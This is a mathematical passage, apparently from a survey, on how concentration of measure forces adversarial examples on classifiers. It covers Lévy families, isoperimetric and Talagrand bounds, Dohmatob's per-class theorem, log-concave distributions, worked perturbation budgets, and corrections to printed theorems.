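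That is hard to believe at a budget of 8/255. If no change of this size alters what a picture shows, the adversary cannot turn a ship into a frog, and the classifier that is wrong on all frogs has an adversarial risk of only 10%. Therefore h(ε, 8/255) is at most 0.1 for every ε up to 10%. If such changes can turn a small share δ of the other pictures into frogs, the upper bound is 0.1 + δ.

Concentration under the adversary's distance is therefore the theorem's most demanding premise. The usual measure of adversarial risk assumes that perturbations within the budget preserve the true label. When several classes are common, this assumption rules out strong concentration at the same budget. The theorem can force the risk close to 1 only when the budget is large enough to change the true labels of most inputs. This happens on the spaces where the theorem is strongest, such as long strings of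 random bits, as the majority function showed.

The restriction does not make image classifiers safe, because the actual risk may be large even when the lower bound h(ε, b) is small. The classifier that is wrong only about frogs is also no more realistic than the one that is wrong only on the far side of a Gaussian cluster. But if labels are stable, concentration alone cannot explain why trained classifiers with a few per cent error fail on a third or more of CIFAR-10 pictures at this budget.

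### Perfect classifiers

The theorem does not apply to a classifier without errors. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues regard this as a limitation of results based on the error region, and they credit Shafahi and colleagues with removing it. Shafahi and colleagues studied classes with bounded densities on the unit cube. They proved that if the classifier assigns a class less than half the cube, most inputs of that class are either misclassified or close to an input with a different predicted label.

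This result covers perfect classifiers only because it counts changes of prediction. When a perfect classifier changes its prediction, the new prediction is also correct, because the adversary has turned the input into a genuine member of another class. The change comes from the problem itself, not from an error by the classifier.

The theorem applies even when the error is very small. Under the standard Gaussian, reducing the error from 1% to one in a million raises b1 only from 2.33 to 4.75. In 10,000 dimensions, where two random points are about 141 apart, a classifier can keep its adversarial risk below one half at budget 10 only if its error is below about 10⁻²³. No feasible amount of testing could confirm such a low error rate, and a learner with a limited number of examples is unlikely to achieve it on most problems.

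### From existence to an attack

The proof shows that an error lies nearby but not how to find it. Suppose again that the inputs are Gaussian in 10,000 dimensions and that the classifier errs when the first coordinate exceeds 2.33. An adversary who knows this can cause an error on a typical input by increasing its first coordinate by about 2.33. A random step of the same length changes that coordinate by only about 0.02. Random noise of this size therefore rarely causes an error, even though nearly every input is close to one.

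The adversary has to know something about both the classifier and the true labels to choose the direction. The theorem assumes that the adversary has complete knowledge of the error region and unlimited computation. Showing that an efficient attack exists requires a separate proof, which is available for some of these spaces.

The theorem also does not identify which inputs are safe from the adversary. With γ = 1%, a random input is safe with probability at most 1%, but an adversary targeting a specific input, such as the photograph of a particular person, may find that it is one of the safe ones.

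## Which mathematical spaces are normal Lévy families, and how this is proved

Mahloujifar and colleagues name seven kinds of space as normal Lévy families and cite the mathematical literature for the proofs. The table gives an explicit bound for each, with distances scaled so that the typical distance between two random points stays roughly constant as the dimension grows. Some of the constants come from published theorems and the others from the short proofs below, and sharper constants exist for several rows.

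| Space | Measure | Distance and scaling | Bound on α(b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere of dimension n, radius 1 | Uniform | Shortest arc, unscaled | ½·exp(−(n−1)b²/2) |
| Gaussian space | Standard normal | Euclidean, divided by √n | ½·exp(−nb²/2) |
| Unit cube in n dimensions | Volume | Euclidean, divided by √n | ½·exp(−πnb²) |
| Ball of radius 1 in n dimensions | Volume | Euclidean, unscaled | 2·exp(−nb²/4) |
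| Rotations of d-dimensional space, SO(d) | Uniform | Frobenius, divided by √d | 2·exp(−d(d−2)b²/16) |
| Strings of n independent entries | Any product measure | Hamming, divided by n | 2·exp(−nb²) |
| Permutations of n items | Uniform | Hamming, divided by n | 2·exp(−nb²/4) |

The special orthogonal group SO(d) consists of the d × d rotation matrices. The Frobenius distance between two matrices is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries. The exponent for rotations grows like d² because a rotation has d(d−1)/2 degrees of freedom, and this number corresponds to n.

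### Isoperimetry and convexity

Because caps grow slowest on the sphere, α(b) is the share of the area that the b-enlargement of a hemisphere leaves out, namely the points more than b beyond the equator. The slice of the sphere at latitude t has an area proportional to cosⁿ⁻¹ t, so

α(b) = ∫_b^{π/2} cosⁿ⁻¹ t dt / (2·∫₀^{π/2} cosⁿ⁻¹ t dt).

Since cos(b + s) ≤ cos b · cos s, the upper integral is at most cosⁿ⁻¹ b times the integral from 0 to π/2. So α(b) ≤ ½·cosⁿ⁻¹ b, which is at most ½·exp(−(n−1)b²/2). The cosine is close to 1 near the equator, but raising it to the power n−1 makes the measure farther away negligible when n is large. The same bound holds for straight-line distance because it is never longer than the arc.

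For the ball, the Brunn–Minkowski inequality gives a bound without our having to find the slowest-growing set. It implies that the midpoints between points of a set A and points of a set C fill a volume of at least √(vol A · vol C). Let A fill at least half of the ball, and let C be the part farther than b from A. Any point of A is then more than b from any point of C, so their midpoint lies within √(1 − b²/4) of the centre. The midpoints therefore fill at most a fraction (1 − b²/4)^(n/2) of the ball, which gives μ(A)·μ(C) ≤ (1 − b²/4)ⁿ ≤ exp(−nb²/4). Since μ(A) ≥ 1/2, it follows that μ(C) ≤ 2·exp(−nb²/4).

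The bound for the cube follows from the Gaussian bound. Dohmatob (2018) observes in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness* that applying the normal distribution function Φ to each coordinate turns a Gaussian point into a uniform point of the cube and shortens every distance by a factor of at least √(2π).

### From averages to enlargements

Exact isoperimetric inequalities are known for few spaces. Many other proofs show instead that, for some constant c, every 1-Lipschitz function F with mean m satisfies

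Pr[ F ≥ m + t ] ≤ exp(−c·t²).

The same bound holds below the mean, because −F is also 1-Lipschitz. It follows that

α(b) ≤ 2·exp(−c·b²/2).

As in the earlier argument with medians, let F(x) be the distance from x to a set A of measure at least 1/2, and let m be the mean of F. Since F equals 0 on A, it is m below its mean with probability at least 1/2. Hence exp(−cm²) ≥ 1/2, or cm² ≤ ln 2. If b ≥ m, a point lies outside A_b only if F exceeds its mean by at least b − m, which has probability at most exp(−c(b − m)²). Since (b − m)² ≥ b²/2 − m², this is at most exp(cm²)·exp(−cb²/2) ≤ 2 exp(−cb²/2). If b < m, this bound exceeds 1/2, so it holds because A_b contains A.

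The bounds for rotations, permutations and products all come from this step, with different values of c.

### Positive curvature

Gromov extended Lévy's inequality from the sphere to all spaces with positive Ricci curvature. Ricci curvature measures how much neighbouring shortest paths converge, averaged over directions. On a globe, for example, two travellers who leave the equator side by side and head due north meet at the pole. When the curvature is positive, the region outside a growing set shrinks faster than it would in flat space. If the curvature is at least R everywhere, the inequality for 1-Lipschitz functions holds with c = R/2.

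The unit sphere has R = n − 1. The rotation group with the Frobenius distance has R = (d − 2)/4, so c = (d − 2)/8 and, before distances are scaled, α(b) ≤ 2·exp(−(d−2)b²/16). Two random rotations are about √(2d) apart, and dividing distances by √d gives the bound in the table.

### Martingales

For permutations, let F be a 1-Lipschitz function under the Hamming distance, and reveal a random permutation one position at a time. After each step, average F over all permutations that agree with the positions revealed so far. These averages form a martingale, meaning that the expected next value equals the present one. The martingale starts at the mean of F and ends at the value of F at the random permutation.

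We need to limit how much one step can change the average. Suppose the next position could hold either item i or item j. Swapping i and j pairs each permutation in the first case with one in the second that differs from it in only two positions, so the two averages differ by at most 2. By the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, a martingale with n steps whose possible next values always lie within a range of length r has c = 2/(n·r²). With r = 2 this is 1/(2n), so α(b) ≤ 2·exp(−b²/(4n)) in plain Hamming distance.

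The entries of a permutation are not independent, since each item appears only once, but after one entry is changed, a swap restores a valid permutation by changing just one other entry. If the entries are independent, no second change is needed and r = 1. The resulting inequality, with c = 2/n, is McDiarmid's inequality.

### Talagrand's inequality for products

In a product space, the n entries are independent but need not have the same distribution or even be numbers. Mahloujifar and colleagues base their results for these spaces on an inequality of Talagrand from 1995. For every set A of positive measure,

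μ(A_b) ≥ 1 − exp(−b²/n)/μ(A),

where b counts changed entries. McDiarmid's inequality gives the same bound by the argument above, with μ(A) in place of 1/2, but Talagrand's own proof is different. It adds one entry at a time and keeps track of the average of exp(t·f), where f(x) is the Hamming distance from x to A.

Suppose the bound holds for strings of n entries, and consider strings with one more. To reach A from such a string, we can either keep the last entry and change the others until the string belongs to A, or replace the last entry, which adds 1 to the distance but gives us more freedom with the others. Keeping the last entry gives a small bound on the distance when that entry is common in A, and replacing it limits the bound when the entry is rare. Using the smaller bound for each last entry, Talagrand shows that an additional entry multiplies the estimate by at most exp(t²/4).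 Hence the average of exp(t·f) is at most exp(nt²/4)/μ(A), and choosing t = 2b/n gives the inequality.

Independence is essential here. If a string consists of n copies of a single random bit, it is all zeros or all ones, each with probability 1/2, and α(b) stays at 1/2 until b reaches n. If entries depend on one another only within separate groups, we can treat each group as a single entry, but n then counts groups, and one change may replace an entire group.

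### Spectral gaps and logarithmic Sobolev inequalities

Analysts have another approach, which compares how much a function varies over the whole space with how steep it is from point to point. Power (2026), in *Geometric Functional Inequalities for Markov Processes*, introduces the two main inequalities of this kind. A Poincaré inequality with constant γ > 0 requires, for every smooth function G,

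Var(G) ≤ (1/γ)·E[ |∇G|² ],

where ∇G is the gradient. The largest possible γ is the spectral gap. A logarithmic Sobolev inequality with constant λ > 0 requires

Ent(e^G) ≤ (1/(2λ))·E[ |∇G|²·e^G ],

where Ent(H) = E[H ln H] − E[H]·ln E[H].

Herbst's argument derives Gaussian-type concentration from the logarithmic Sobolev inequality. Let G = sF, where F is 1-Lipschitz with mean m, and let M(s) be the average of exp(sF). The inequality then implies that the derivative of ln M(s)/s with respect to s is at most 1/(2λ). Since ln M(s)/s tends to m as s tends to 0, M(s) ≤ exp(sm + s²/(2λ)). Markov's inequality with s = λt then gives Pr[F ≥ m + t] ≤ exp(−λt²/2), so c = λ/2.

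A Poincaré inequality gives only exponential decay. Start from a set of measure at least 1/2, and let v(b) be the probability outside its b-enlargement. Consider the function that is 0 on this enlargement and rises with distance until it reaches the value s. Its variance is at least s²·v(b + s)/2, while its gradient is nonzero only on a region of measure v(b) − v(b + s). The Poincaré inequality therefore gives

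v(b + s) ≤ v(b)/(1 + γs²/2).

With s = √(2/γ), each further step of this length at least halves what remains outside, much as in an expander graph.

Power shows that the exponential distribution on the positive half-line satisfies a Poincaré inequality with γ = 1/4 but no logarithmic Sobolev inequality. If all the factors of a product satisfy one of these inequalities, the product does too, and its constant is the smallest of theirs. For n independent exponential coordinates, γ is therefore still 1/4, so concentration has the same exponential form in every dimension.

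Both inequalities also still hold after moderate changes to the distribution. Multiplying the density by a function with values between positive numbers m and M divides the constant by at most M/m. This ratio can be enormous. For the density on the line proportional to exp(−x⁴ + ax²), which has two peaks when a > 0, the method guarantees a constant of at least 2a·exp(−a²), which is below one in a million at a = 4. Power notes that mixtures of well-separated Gaussians have very poor constants even though each component is as good as possible. A mixture keeps a good constant if its components overlap enough.

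### Dohmatob's theorem for separate classes

Data with several classes may well be such a mixture, so Dohmatob (ICML 2019) assumes concentration within each class rather than in the data as a whole.

The assumption is a transport inequality. For two probability distributions ν and μ, the Wasserstein distance W₂(ν, μ) is the smallest root-mean-square distance by which we can move the probability of one to obtain the other. The relative entropy KL(ν‖μ) measures how much ν differs from μ in information terms. The inequality with constant σ² requires, for every ν,

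W₂(ν, μ) ≤ σ·√(2·KL(ν‖μ)).

A logarithmic Sobolev inequality implies it, with σ² = 1/λ.

Katalin Marton found a short way to derive concentration from such an inequality. Let B be a set, and let C be the points farther than b from B. Restrict μ to B and, separately, to C, rescaling each to a probability distribution. Their relative entropies to μ are ln(1/μ(B)) and ln(1/μ(C)). Moving one restricted distribution to the other costs at least b, and going by way of μ gives

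b ≤ σ·√(2·ln(1/μ(B))) + σ·√(2·ln(1/μ(C))).

Now let μ be the distribution of inputs with true label k, and B the set of inputs to which the classifier gives any other label. If the classifier has error ε_k on class k, then μ(B) = ε_k. Write b₀ = σ·√(2·ln(1/ε_k)). For any budget b ≥ b₀, the share of class k that resists attack is at most

exp(−(b − b₀)²/(2σ²)).

The average distance from an input of class k to B is at most b₀ + σ·√(π/2).

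Treating classes separately helps a lot when they lie far apart. For example, two Gaussian clusters might have standard deviation 1 in every direction and centres 100 apart. For the data as a whole, α stays near 1/2 for distances up to almost 100, so the theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues gives no useful bound at small budgets. But when the clusters are treated separately, a classifier that errs on 1% of each has b₀ = 3.03, and a budget of 6.07 leaves at most 1% of each cluster safe.

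This also removes the conflict between concentration and stable labels. If a CIFAR-10 classifier errs only on frogs, Dohmatob's theorem implies nothing about ships, and no ship has to lie close to a frog. The difficulty can return within a class, however. If photographs of frogs form separate clusters, a classifier may fail on one cluster while the others remain far from any mistake.

Dohmatob uses the corrupted-instance definition of an adversarial example. In the main theorem, each class occupies its own smooth surface and the adversary moves along that surface, so the perturbed input keeps its true label if the surfaces do not meet. The theorem covers Gaussians with unequal variances, spheres and other spaces of positive curvature. It also recovers, up to constants, the bound of Gilmer and colleagues for concentric spheres.

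A corollary extends the result to other distances, but it is false when the adversary may change each of p coordinates by a fixed amount. For this case it gives a critical change of b₀/√p. Suppose the data are standard Gaussian in 10,000 dimensions and the classifier errs when the first coordinate exceeds 2.33, which happens 1% of the time. According to the corollary, changes of 0.061 per coordinate would leave at most 1% of inputs safe. But such changes can cause an error only when the first coordinate exceeds 2.27, so almost 99% of inputs remain safe. The mistake is to assume that a perturbation of a given Euclidean length is spread evenly over all coordinates. The corollary is correct for distances such as the sum of absolute changes.

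Dohmatob also trained a small convolutional network to 98% accuracy on the handwritten digits in MNIST, then attacked it with a limit on how much each pixel could change. As the limit increased, accuracy fell slowly at first and then rapidly to chance. Dohmatob took this pattern as a sign that the data may be concentrated. This is weak evidence, because the prediction of this pattern came from the faulty part of the corollary, and because a poorly placed decision boundary can produce the same curve on data that are not concentrated.

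### Log-concave distributions

Dohmatob's abstract gives log-concave densities as an example, but the theorem requires a stronger condition. A density is log-concave if it has the form exp(−V) with V convex. Gaussian densities, exponential densities and the uniform density on any convex body are all log-concave. In flat space, Dohmatob's condition requires V to have a second derivative of at least 1/σ² in every direction. The exponential density fails this condition because its V is linear.

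In 1995, Kannan, Lovász and Simonovits made a conjecture about how well log-concave distributions concentrate in general. It states that all isotropic log-concave distributions, in every dimension, satisfy a Poincaré inequality with the same constant γ > 0. A distribution is isotropic if it has mean zero and variance 1 in every direction. The first bound allowed 1/γ to grow in proportion to the dimension n. Over three decades, Chen, Klartag, Lehec and others reduced this growth to a power of log n.

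The Kannan-Lovász-Simonovits (KLS) conjecture has now been proved. Song and Zhang (2026), in *An O(1) Bound for the KLS Constant*, removed the last dependence on dimension from the bound in a version dated 4 October 2026. Bizeul, Klartag and Lehec (2026), in *Presenting a proof of the Kannan-Lovász-Simonovits conjecture*, completed a proof using a criterion from an earlier version of Song and Zhang's paper. Bizeul, Klartag and Lehec state that ChatGPT found most of their proofs and ideas. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Dimension-Free Bound on the Poincaré Constant of Isotropic Log-Concave Measures*, gave an explicit bound, 1/γ ≤ 25.

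With this value, the halving argument gives a concrete bound. For any isotropic log-concave distribution, each additional distance of √50, or about 7.1, at least halves the probability outside an enlarged set. Typical distances are the same as for the Gaussian, so we again divide by √n and obtain

α_n(b) ≤ exp(−0.098·√n·b).

Isotropic log-concave distributions therefore form concentrated Lévy families in the sense of Alon and Milman, but not always normal ones. One exception is the uniform distribution on a regular simplex, the n-dimensional version of a triangle. The distance from a random point to any one face has a nearly exponential distribution, so no Gaussian-type bound can hold at this scale.

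The choice of scale changes the classification again. As Bizeul and colleagues note, the diameter of an isotropic simplex is of order n, much larger than typical distances. If we divide by the diameter instead, the bound becomes k₁·exp(−k₂·n·b) with b at most 1. Since b ≥ b², the simplices now meet the definition of a normal Lévy family, although the rescaling does not make the adversary's task any easier.

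If the variances are unequal, 1/γ is at most 25 times the largest variance in any direction. Typical distances depend on the sum of the variances. A log-concave distribution is therefore strongly concentrated relative to typical distances when no single direction accounts for much of the total variance.

### Random convolutional networks

In the results so far, the input is random and the classifier is arbitrary. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) uses concentration on the rotation group to study the opposite case, in which the input is fixed and the network's weights are random.

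The input consists of n positions, each with a vector of d numbers, and the network's prediction is the sign of its output. The first layer is convolutional, so it applies the same weights at every position. Rotations leave the distribution of these weights unchanged, as they do for independent Gaussian weights. The later layers may have any weights that are independent of the first layer's, but every activation function must be odd, meaning that σ(−x) = −σ(x), and d must be even.

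Rotating the vectors at all positions by the same random rotation has the same effect on the output's distribution as drawing new first-layer weights. The output of a random network at the fixed input x₀ therefore behaves like that of a fixed network at a randomly rotated copy of x₀. Because the network is odd, negating its input negates its output, and negating the input is itself a rotation when d is even. So at least half of the rotated copies give an output of at least 0, and at least half give an output of at most 0. By concentration on SO(d), almost every copy is close to one with output at least 0 and to one with output at most 0.

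Write ‖x₀‖ for the length of the input and ‖x₀‖_sp for the largest factor by which x₀, viewed as a d × n matrix, can stretch a vector. With probability at least 1 − 2·exp(−τ²/32) over the random weights, either the output at x₀ is exactly 0 or a perturbation of length

τ·‖x₀‖_sp/√(d − 2)

is enough to change its sign. Since ‖x₀‖_sp is at most ‖x₀‖, the relative change is at most of order 1/√d. It is smaller when the vectors at different positions point in varied directions.

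For a probability of 99%, τ must be about 13, so the bound is informative only when d is in the hundreds or the input is favourable. A colour photograph read pixel by pixel has d = 3, which the theorem excludes. Daniely proves a similar result for networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative values by 0. That result requires a fixed number of layers, independent Gaussian weights and enough channels in every layer. Earlier work on fully connected random networks also showed that gradient methods find the perturbation. This proof gives no algorithm for finding it.

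The result does not assume that the data are concentrated. But it concerns networks before training, and training destroys the symmetry the proof depends on. It also counts changes in prediction rather than errors.

### Are natural spaces usually Lévy families?

Mahloujifar and colleagues remark that natural spaces seem "more likely to be Lévy families than not", but their examples support this only for a narrow meaning of "natural". Gaussian space, the cube and the product spaces have independent coordinates. The sphere, the rotation group and the permutations have symmetries that can move any point to any other while preserving distances and probabilities. The ball has neither property, but it is convex and rotationally symmetric. Mathematicians study such spaces partly because independence and symmetry make proofs possible, so the list is a poor sample of the distributions that occur in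 practice.

The theorem on log-concave distributions makes the remark more plausible because it requires neither independence nor symmetry. However, it excludes data in well-separated clusters, since the probability must form a single convex mound.

Photographs meet none of these conditions. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so the coordinates are far from independent, and no known symmetry carries every photograph to every other. If the distribution of photographs were log-concave, the average of two photographs would have at least as high a density as the less likely of the two. But averaging a photograph of a cat with one of a ship gives a double exposure, which is much rarer than either. Photographs could still be concentrated, because these conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The entries of a random permutation, for example, are dependent but can concentrate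 nearly as well as independent ones.

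## How the constants, the dimension and the scale of the metric enter the bound

For a normal Lévy family, the two-step theorem turns into an explicit formula for the adversary's budget. By definition, α_n(b) ≤ k1·exp(−k2·n·b²). The right-hand side drops below ε once b exceeds √(ln(k1/ε)/(k2·n)), and this first distance brings more than half of all inputs within reach of an error. A further distance of √(ln(k1/γ)/(k2·n)) leaves at most a share γ out of reach. The adversarial risk is therefore at least 1 − γ for every budget

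b > (√ln(k1/ε) + √ln(k1/γ)) / √(k2·n).

This is the main part of Theorem 3.7 of Mahloujifar and colleagues, with one correction explained below. Another part of the theorem bounds the average distance an adversary must move inputs to raise the error to a target ρ of at least 1/2:

Rob_ρ ≤ [ (1 − ε)·√ln(k1/ε) + (k1·√π/2)·erf(√ln(k1/(1−ρ))) ] / √(k2·n).

The error function erf comes from integrating exp(−k2·n·z²) and never exceeds 1, so the bound stays finite even for ρ = 1. For the standard Gaussian in plain Euclidean distance, k1 = 1/2 and 1/2 takes the place of k2·n. With ε = 1% and ρ = 1, the bound is 3.40, compared with the 2.70 from the exact concentration function and the true value of 2.33 for a half-space.

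### An error in the printed theorem

The full version of the paper prints the main condition with both logarithms under a single root:

b > √(ln(k1/ε) + ln(k1/γ)) / √(k2·n).

Mahloujifar and colleagues give the same formula in Theorem 3.6 of the AAAI version. The root of a sum is smaller than the sum of the roots, so the printed condition requires a smaller budget than the argument supports.

A Gaussian half-space is a counterexample to the printed condition. With ε = γ = 0.01, both logarithms equal ln 50 = 3.91, and the printed formula gives a budget of √(2 × 7.82) = 3.96. A half-space of measure 1% must be enlarged by 4.65 to cover 99%. Enlarging it by 3.96 covers only 94.8%, which leaves 5.2% of inputs safe instead of at most 1%. The sum of the roots gives a budget of 5.59, which exceeds the required 4.65.

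Increasing k1 cannot correct the printed formula. As ε and γ shrink together, the distance required for a half-space approaches 2·√(2·ln(1/ε)), but the printed budget approaches 2·√(ln(1/ε)) for any fixed k1, which is too small by a factor of √2 in the limit. The sum of the roots has the correct limit.

The proof in the full version indicates that the bound should be a sum of two roots, because it splits the budget into b1 + b2 and requires each part to exceed its own root. (It also prints k1·exp(−k2·n·b1²) > ε where it needs the opposite inequality.) A 2019 paper on learning by the same three researchers, Diochnos and colleagues, states the sum correctly and attributes it to the earlier work. Multiplying the printed budget by √2 also corrects the bound while keeping a single root, since √x + √y ≤ √(2(x + y)). The slip therefore affects the constants but not the dependence on n.

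### The two constants and the two probabilities

The constant k2 is the rate of decay, and it affects the budget as the dimension n does. Quadrupling either one halves the budget. The constant k1 is inside a logarithm, so it matters much less. For the Gaussian at ε = γ = 1%, using k1 = 2 instead of 1/2 raises the budget by 16%, from 5.59 to 6.51.

A wrong k2 is therefore more serious than a wrong k1. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives a bound for the unit cube with rate exp(−πb²) in its introduction but exp(−2πb²)/(2πb) in its theorem. Only the first rate follows from the isoperimetric inequality proved in the paper. The second fails when a high-dimensional cube is cut in half perpendicular to a main diagonal. At b = 2, the enlargement of one half leaves out a volume of about 2.1 × 10⁻¹², more than twice what the theorem's formula permits. Doubling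 k2 by mistake makes every budget 29% too small.

The error ε is a property of the classifier and the remaining safe mass γ is our choice, but both enter the formula in the same way and have only a weak effect. For the Gaussian with γ = 1%, reducing the error from 1% to one in a million raises the budget by 42%, from 5.59 to 7.92. Doubling the dimension nearly cancels this gain, because typical distances grow by 41% while the required budget stays fixed. As far as this bound goes, a classifier with an error of one in a million in 20,000 dimensions is therefore about as exposed as one with an error of 1% in 10,000 dimensions.

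### Exponential decay

A concentrated Lévy family satisfies only α_n(b) ≤ k1·exp(−k2·√n·b). Solving for b as before, we get

b > (ln(k1/ε) + ln(k1/γ)) / (k2·√n).

The budget now adds the logarithms themselves instead of their roots, so a smaller error raises it more. The following budgets are for n = 10,000 and γ = 1%, with both constants equal to 1 and typical distances that don't depend on n.

| Error ε | Gaussian-type decay | Exponential decay |
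|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.043 | 0.092 |
| 1 in 10⁶ | 0.059 | 0.184 |
| 1 in 10¹² | 0.074 | 0.322 |

The bound can be much weaker with actual constants. For isotropic log-concave distributions, the explicit rate of 0.098 derived earlier gives a budget of 94 in plain Euclidean distance at ε = γ = 1%. This is two thirds of the distance between two random points in 10,000 dimensions, and 7% of it in a million dimensions. Most of this loss probably comes from the constant, since a budget of only 5.5 is enough for a half-space along one axis of a product of two-sided exponential distributions with variance 1.

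Some bounds on the mass left outside are Gaussian at moderate distances and exponential beyond a certain point. *Concentration of Measure and Isoperimetric Inequalities in Product Spaces* (Talagrand, 1994) proves such a bound for independent coordinates, where the penalty for changing one value into another can vary. The exponential range starts at a shorter distance if a few possible changes have much larger penalties than the rest. For an adversary who starts from an error of 1% and needs to reach only 99% of inputs, the Gaussian part of the bound may be enough.

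### 1/√n or √n

The abstract of the 2018 paper states that perturbations of size O(√n) are enough, while Theorem 3.7 gives O(1/√n). The two differ only in the unit of distance. If we multiply all distances by n, an enlargement by b in the new unit is one by b/n in the old unit, and the bound becomes

α_n(b) ≤ k1·exp(−k2·b²/n).

The budget grows by the same factor, from order 1/√n to order √n. Diochnos and colleagues define a normal Lévy family this way because it makes the typical size of an input about n. The Gaussian in plain Euclidean distance lies between the two.

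| Unit of distance | Typical distance | Bound on α(b) | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized | constant | k1·exp(−k2·n·b²) | order 1/√n |
| Plain Euclidean, Gaussian or cube | order √n | k1·exp(−k2·b²) | constant |
| Hamming | order n | k1·exp(−k2·b²/n) | order √n |

In each row, the ratio of the budget to the typical distance is of order 1/√n. This ratio does not depend on the unit of distance, so it is the safest way to compare results from different papers.

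It is easy to combine a budget from one row with a distance from another by mistake. In their hypercube paper, Diochnos and colleagues describe the result of Gilmer and colleagues as a bound of O(√n) for unit spheres. Points on a unit sphere are at most 2 apart in Euclidean distance, so a budget of √n would be no restriction. The O(√n) bound is correct for a sphere of radius n, while for radius 1 the distance is of order 1/√n. Similarly, √n bit changes are few for a string of n bits, but a Euclidean distance of √n is the full diameter of the unit cube.

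When the variances are unequal, the n in these formulas is replaced by the sum of the variances, V, divided by the largest variance in any direction. Prescott and colleagues extend the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to this case. In Euclidean distance, the budget needed to go from 1% to 99% is 4.65 times the largest standard deviation, and the typical distance between two points is about √(2V). If one direction accounts for 30% of the total variance, the replacement for n is 3.3 however many coordinates there are, and the required budget is 1.8 times the typical distance. A bound that large gives no reason to expect small perturbations to succeed.

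### Worked budgets for independent coordinates

For n independent coordinates under the Hamming distance, Talagrand's inequality covers sets of any measure directly, so we can skip the intermediate step at one half. The share of inputs outside the b-enlargement of the error region is at most exp(−b²/n)/ε. Setting this equal to γ gives

b = √(n·ln(1/(εγ))).

Here the logarithms of 1/ε and 1/γ do belong under a single root. At ε = γ = 1%, b is about 3.03·√n. The table gives this bound with n set to the number of values in three common image formats: 28 × 28 grey pixels, 32 × 32 colour pixels and 224 × 224 colour pixels. The figures would apply to images only if all the values were independent. For comparison, the table includes the exact asymptotic result for random bits and the two-step theorem with k1 = 2 and k2 = 1.

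| Coordinates n | Random bits, 2.34·√n | Talagrand, 3.03·√n | Two-step theorem, 4.60·√n | Talagrand's budget as a share of n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 66 | 85 | 129 | 10.8% |
| 3,072 | 130 | 168 | 255 | 5.5% |
| 150,528 | 908 | 1,178 | 1,786 | 0.8% |

The budgets in each row differ by a factor of almost two, although all three methods give the same dependence on n. The two-step theorem gives the weakest bound, mainly because it adds two roots, whereas Talagrand's formula has only one. Even with k1 = 1 it would give 4.29·√n. Talagrand also proves a sharper inequality, which gives √(n/2)·(√ln(1/ε) + √ln(1/γ)). This equals the simpler formula when ε = γ and is smaller otherwise. With an error of one in a million and γ = 1%, it lowers the budget only from 4.29·√n to 4.15·√n.

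Suppose instead that the adversary may change a fixed 1% of the coordinates. Then b²/n = 0.0001·n, so the bound depends heavily on the dimension. For n = 3,072, exp(−b²/n) is about 0.74. Dividing this by any error below 74% gives an upper bound on the safe share that is greater than 1, so the inequality does not constrain any useful classifier. Such a classifier can still be vulnerable. For random bits, the exact growth of Hamming balls shows that an error of 1% implies an adversarial risk of about 11% at this budget.

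For n = 150,528, the same budget of 1% of the coordinates is about 1,505 changes, and exp(−b²/n) is about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. The adversarial risk is then at least 1/2 for every classifier with an error above about 6 in 10 million. If the error is 1%, at most about 3 inputs in 100,000 are safe. With this 1% budget, the inequality guarantees a risk of at least 1/2 for a classifier with 1% error once there are about 53,000 independent coordinates.

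The results in these examples depend mostly on the assumption of independence. Replacing each pixel of a 32 × 32 picture with a 7 × 7 block of identical pixels gives a 224 × 224 picture and raises the number of values from 3,072 to 150,528, but changing one original value now means changing 49. If the original values were independent, the budget at ε = γ = 1% rises from 168 to about 8,200, which is still 5.5% of the total and far above the 1,178 in the table. Shafahi and colleagues also conclude that the distribution of the data, rather than its dimension, is the main cause of adversarial vulnerability.

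### Exponentially small errors

Corollary 3.8 in the full version of the 2018 paper describes what happens as n grows. If the error stays above some positive constant, a budget of order 1/√n brings the adversarial risk to 1 − γ for any fixed γ, and the average distance to an error is also of order 1/√n. If the error shrinks with n but stays above exp(−o(n)), where o(n) is any quantity that grows more slowly than n, a budget that tends to zero relative to typical distances still brings the adversarial risk within exp(−o(n)) of 1.

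Even for an error as small as exp(−√n), for example, the first part of the budget in normalized distance is √(√n/(k2·n)), ignoring k1, which is of order n^(−1/4). With n = 10,000 and k2 = 1, it is 0.1. Under exponential decay with the same constants, the first part would be 1 and would not shrink as n grows. The corresponding limit for concentrated Lévy families is therefore exp(−o(√n)).

If the error is exp(−cn) for some constant c > 0, the first part of the budget approaches √(c/k2) instead of shrinking toward zero as n grows, so the theorem no longer guarantees errors close to typical inputs. Gaussian half-spaces show that this limit is real. If the adversary's budget is 10% of the typical distance between two points, a classifier can keep its adversarial risk at or below 1/2 only if its error is at most Φ(−0.1·√(2n)), and a half-space with exactly this error has adversarial risk 1/2.

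| Dimension n | Largest error compatible with a risk of 1/2 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 7.9% |
| 1,000 | 4 in a million |
| 10,000 | about 10⁻⁴⁵ |

In 100 dimensions, an ordinary classifier with 5% error could meet this condition if its mistakes were favourably placed. In 1,000 dimensions, the required accuracy is hard to reach, but a large test set could measure it. In 10,000 dimensions, the required error is again too small for any test to confirm.

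### Small distances and visible changes

A budget can be a small share of the typical distance and still allow a change that people notice. Hamming distance counts how many values change, regardless of the size of each change. The 168 changes for n = 3,072 could replace all three colour values in 56 of the 1,024 pixels, or one value in each of 168 pixels. If black pixels became white, the picture would have obvious specks. At 224 × 224, the 1,178 changes affect at least 393 of the 50,176 pixels, and that many specks would be visible against a clear sky.

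How visible a change is also depends on where it falls. Shafahi and colleagues show a photograph of an ox that a network labels "traffic light" after a small change to all its pixels. This change visibly distorts the smooth sky, but when they restrict the attack to a small subset of pixels, the grass hides it. In another set of examples, they use a Euclidean length of 10. For a 224 × 224 colour picture, this is 2.6% of the cube's diameter, or 6.6 brightness levels out of 255 in each colour value if the change is spread evenly.

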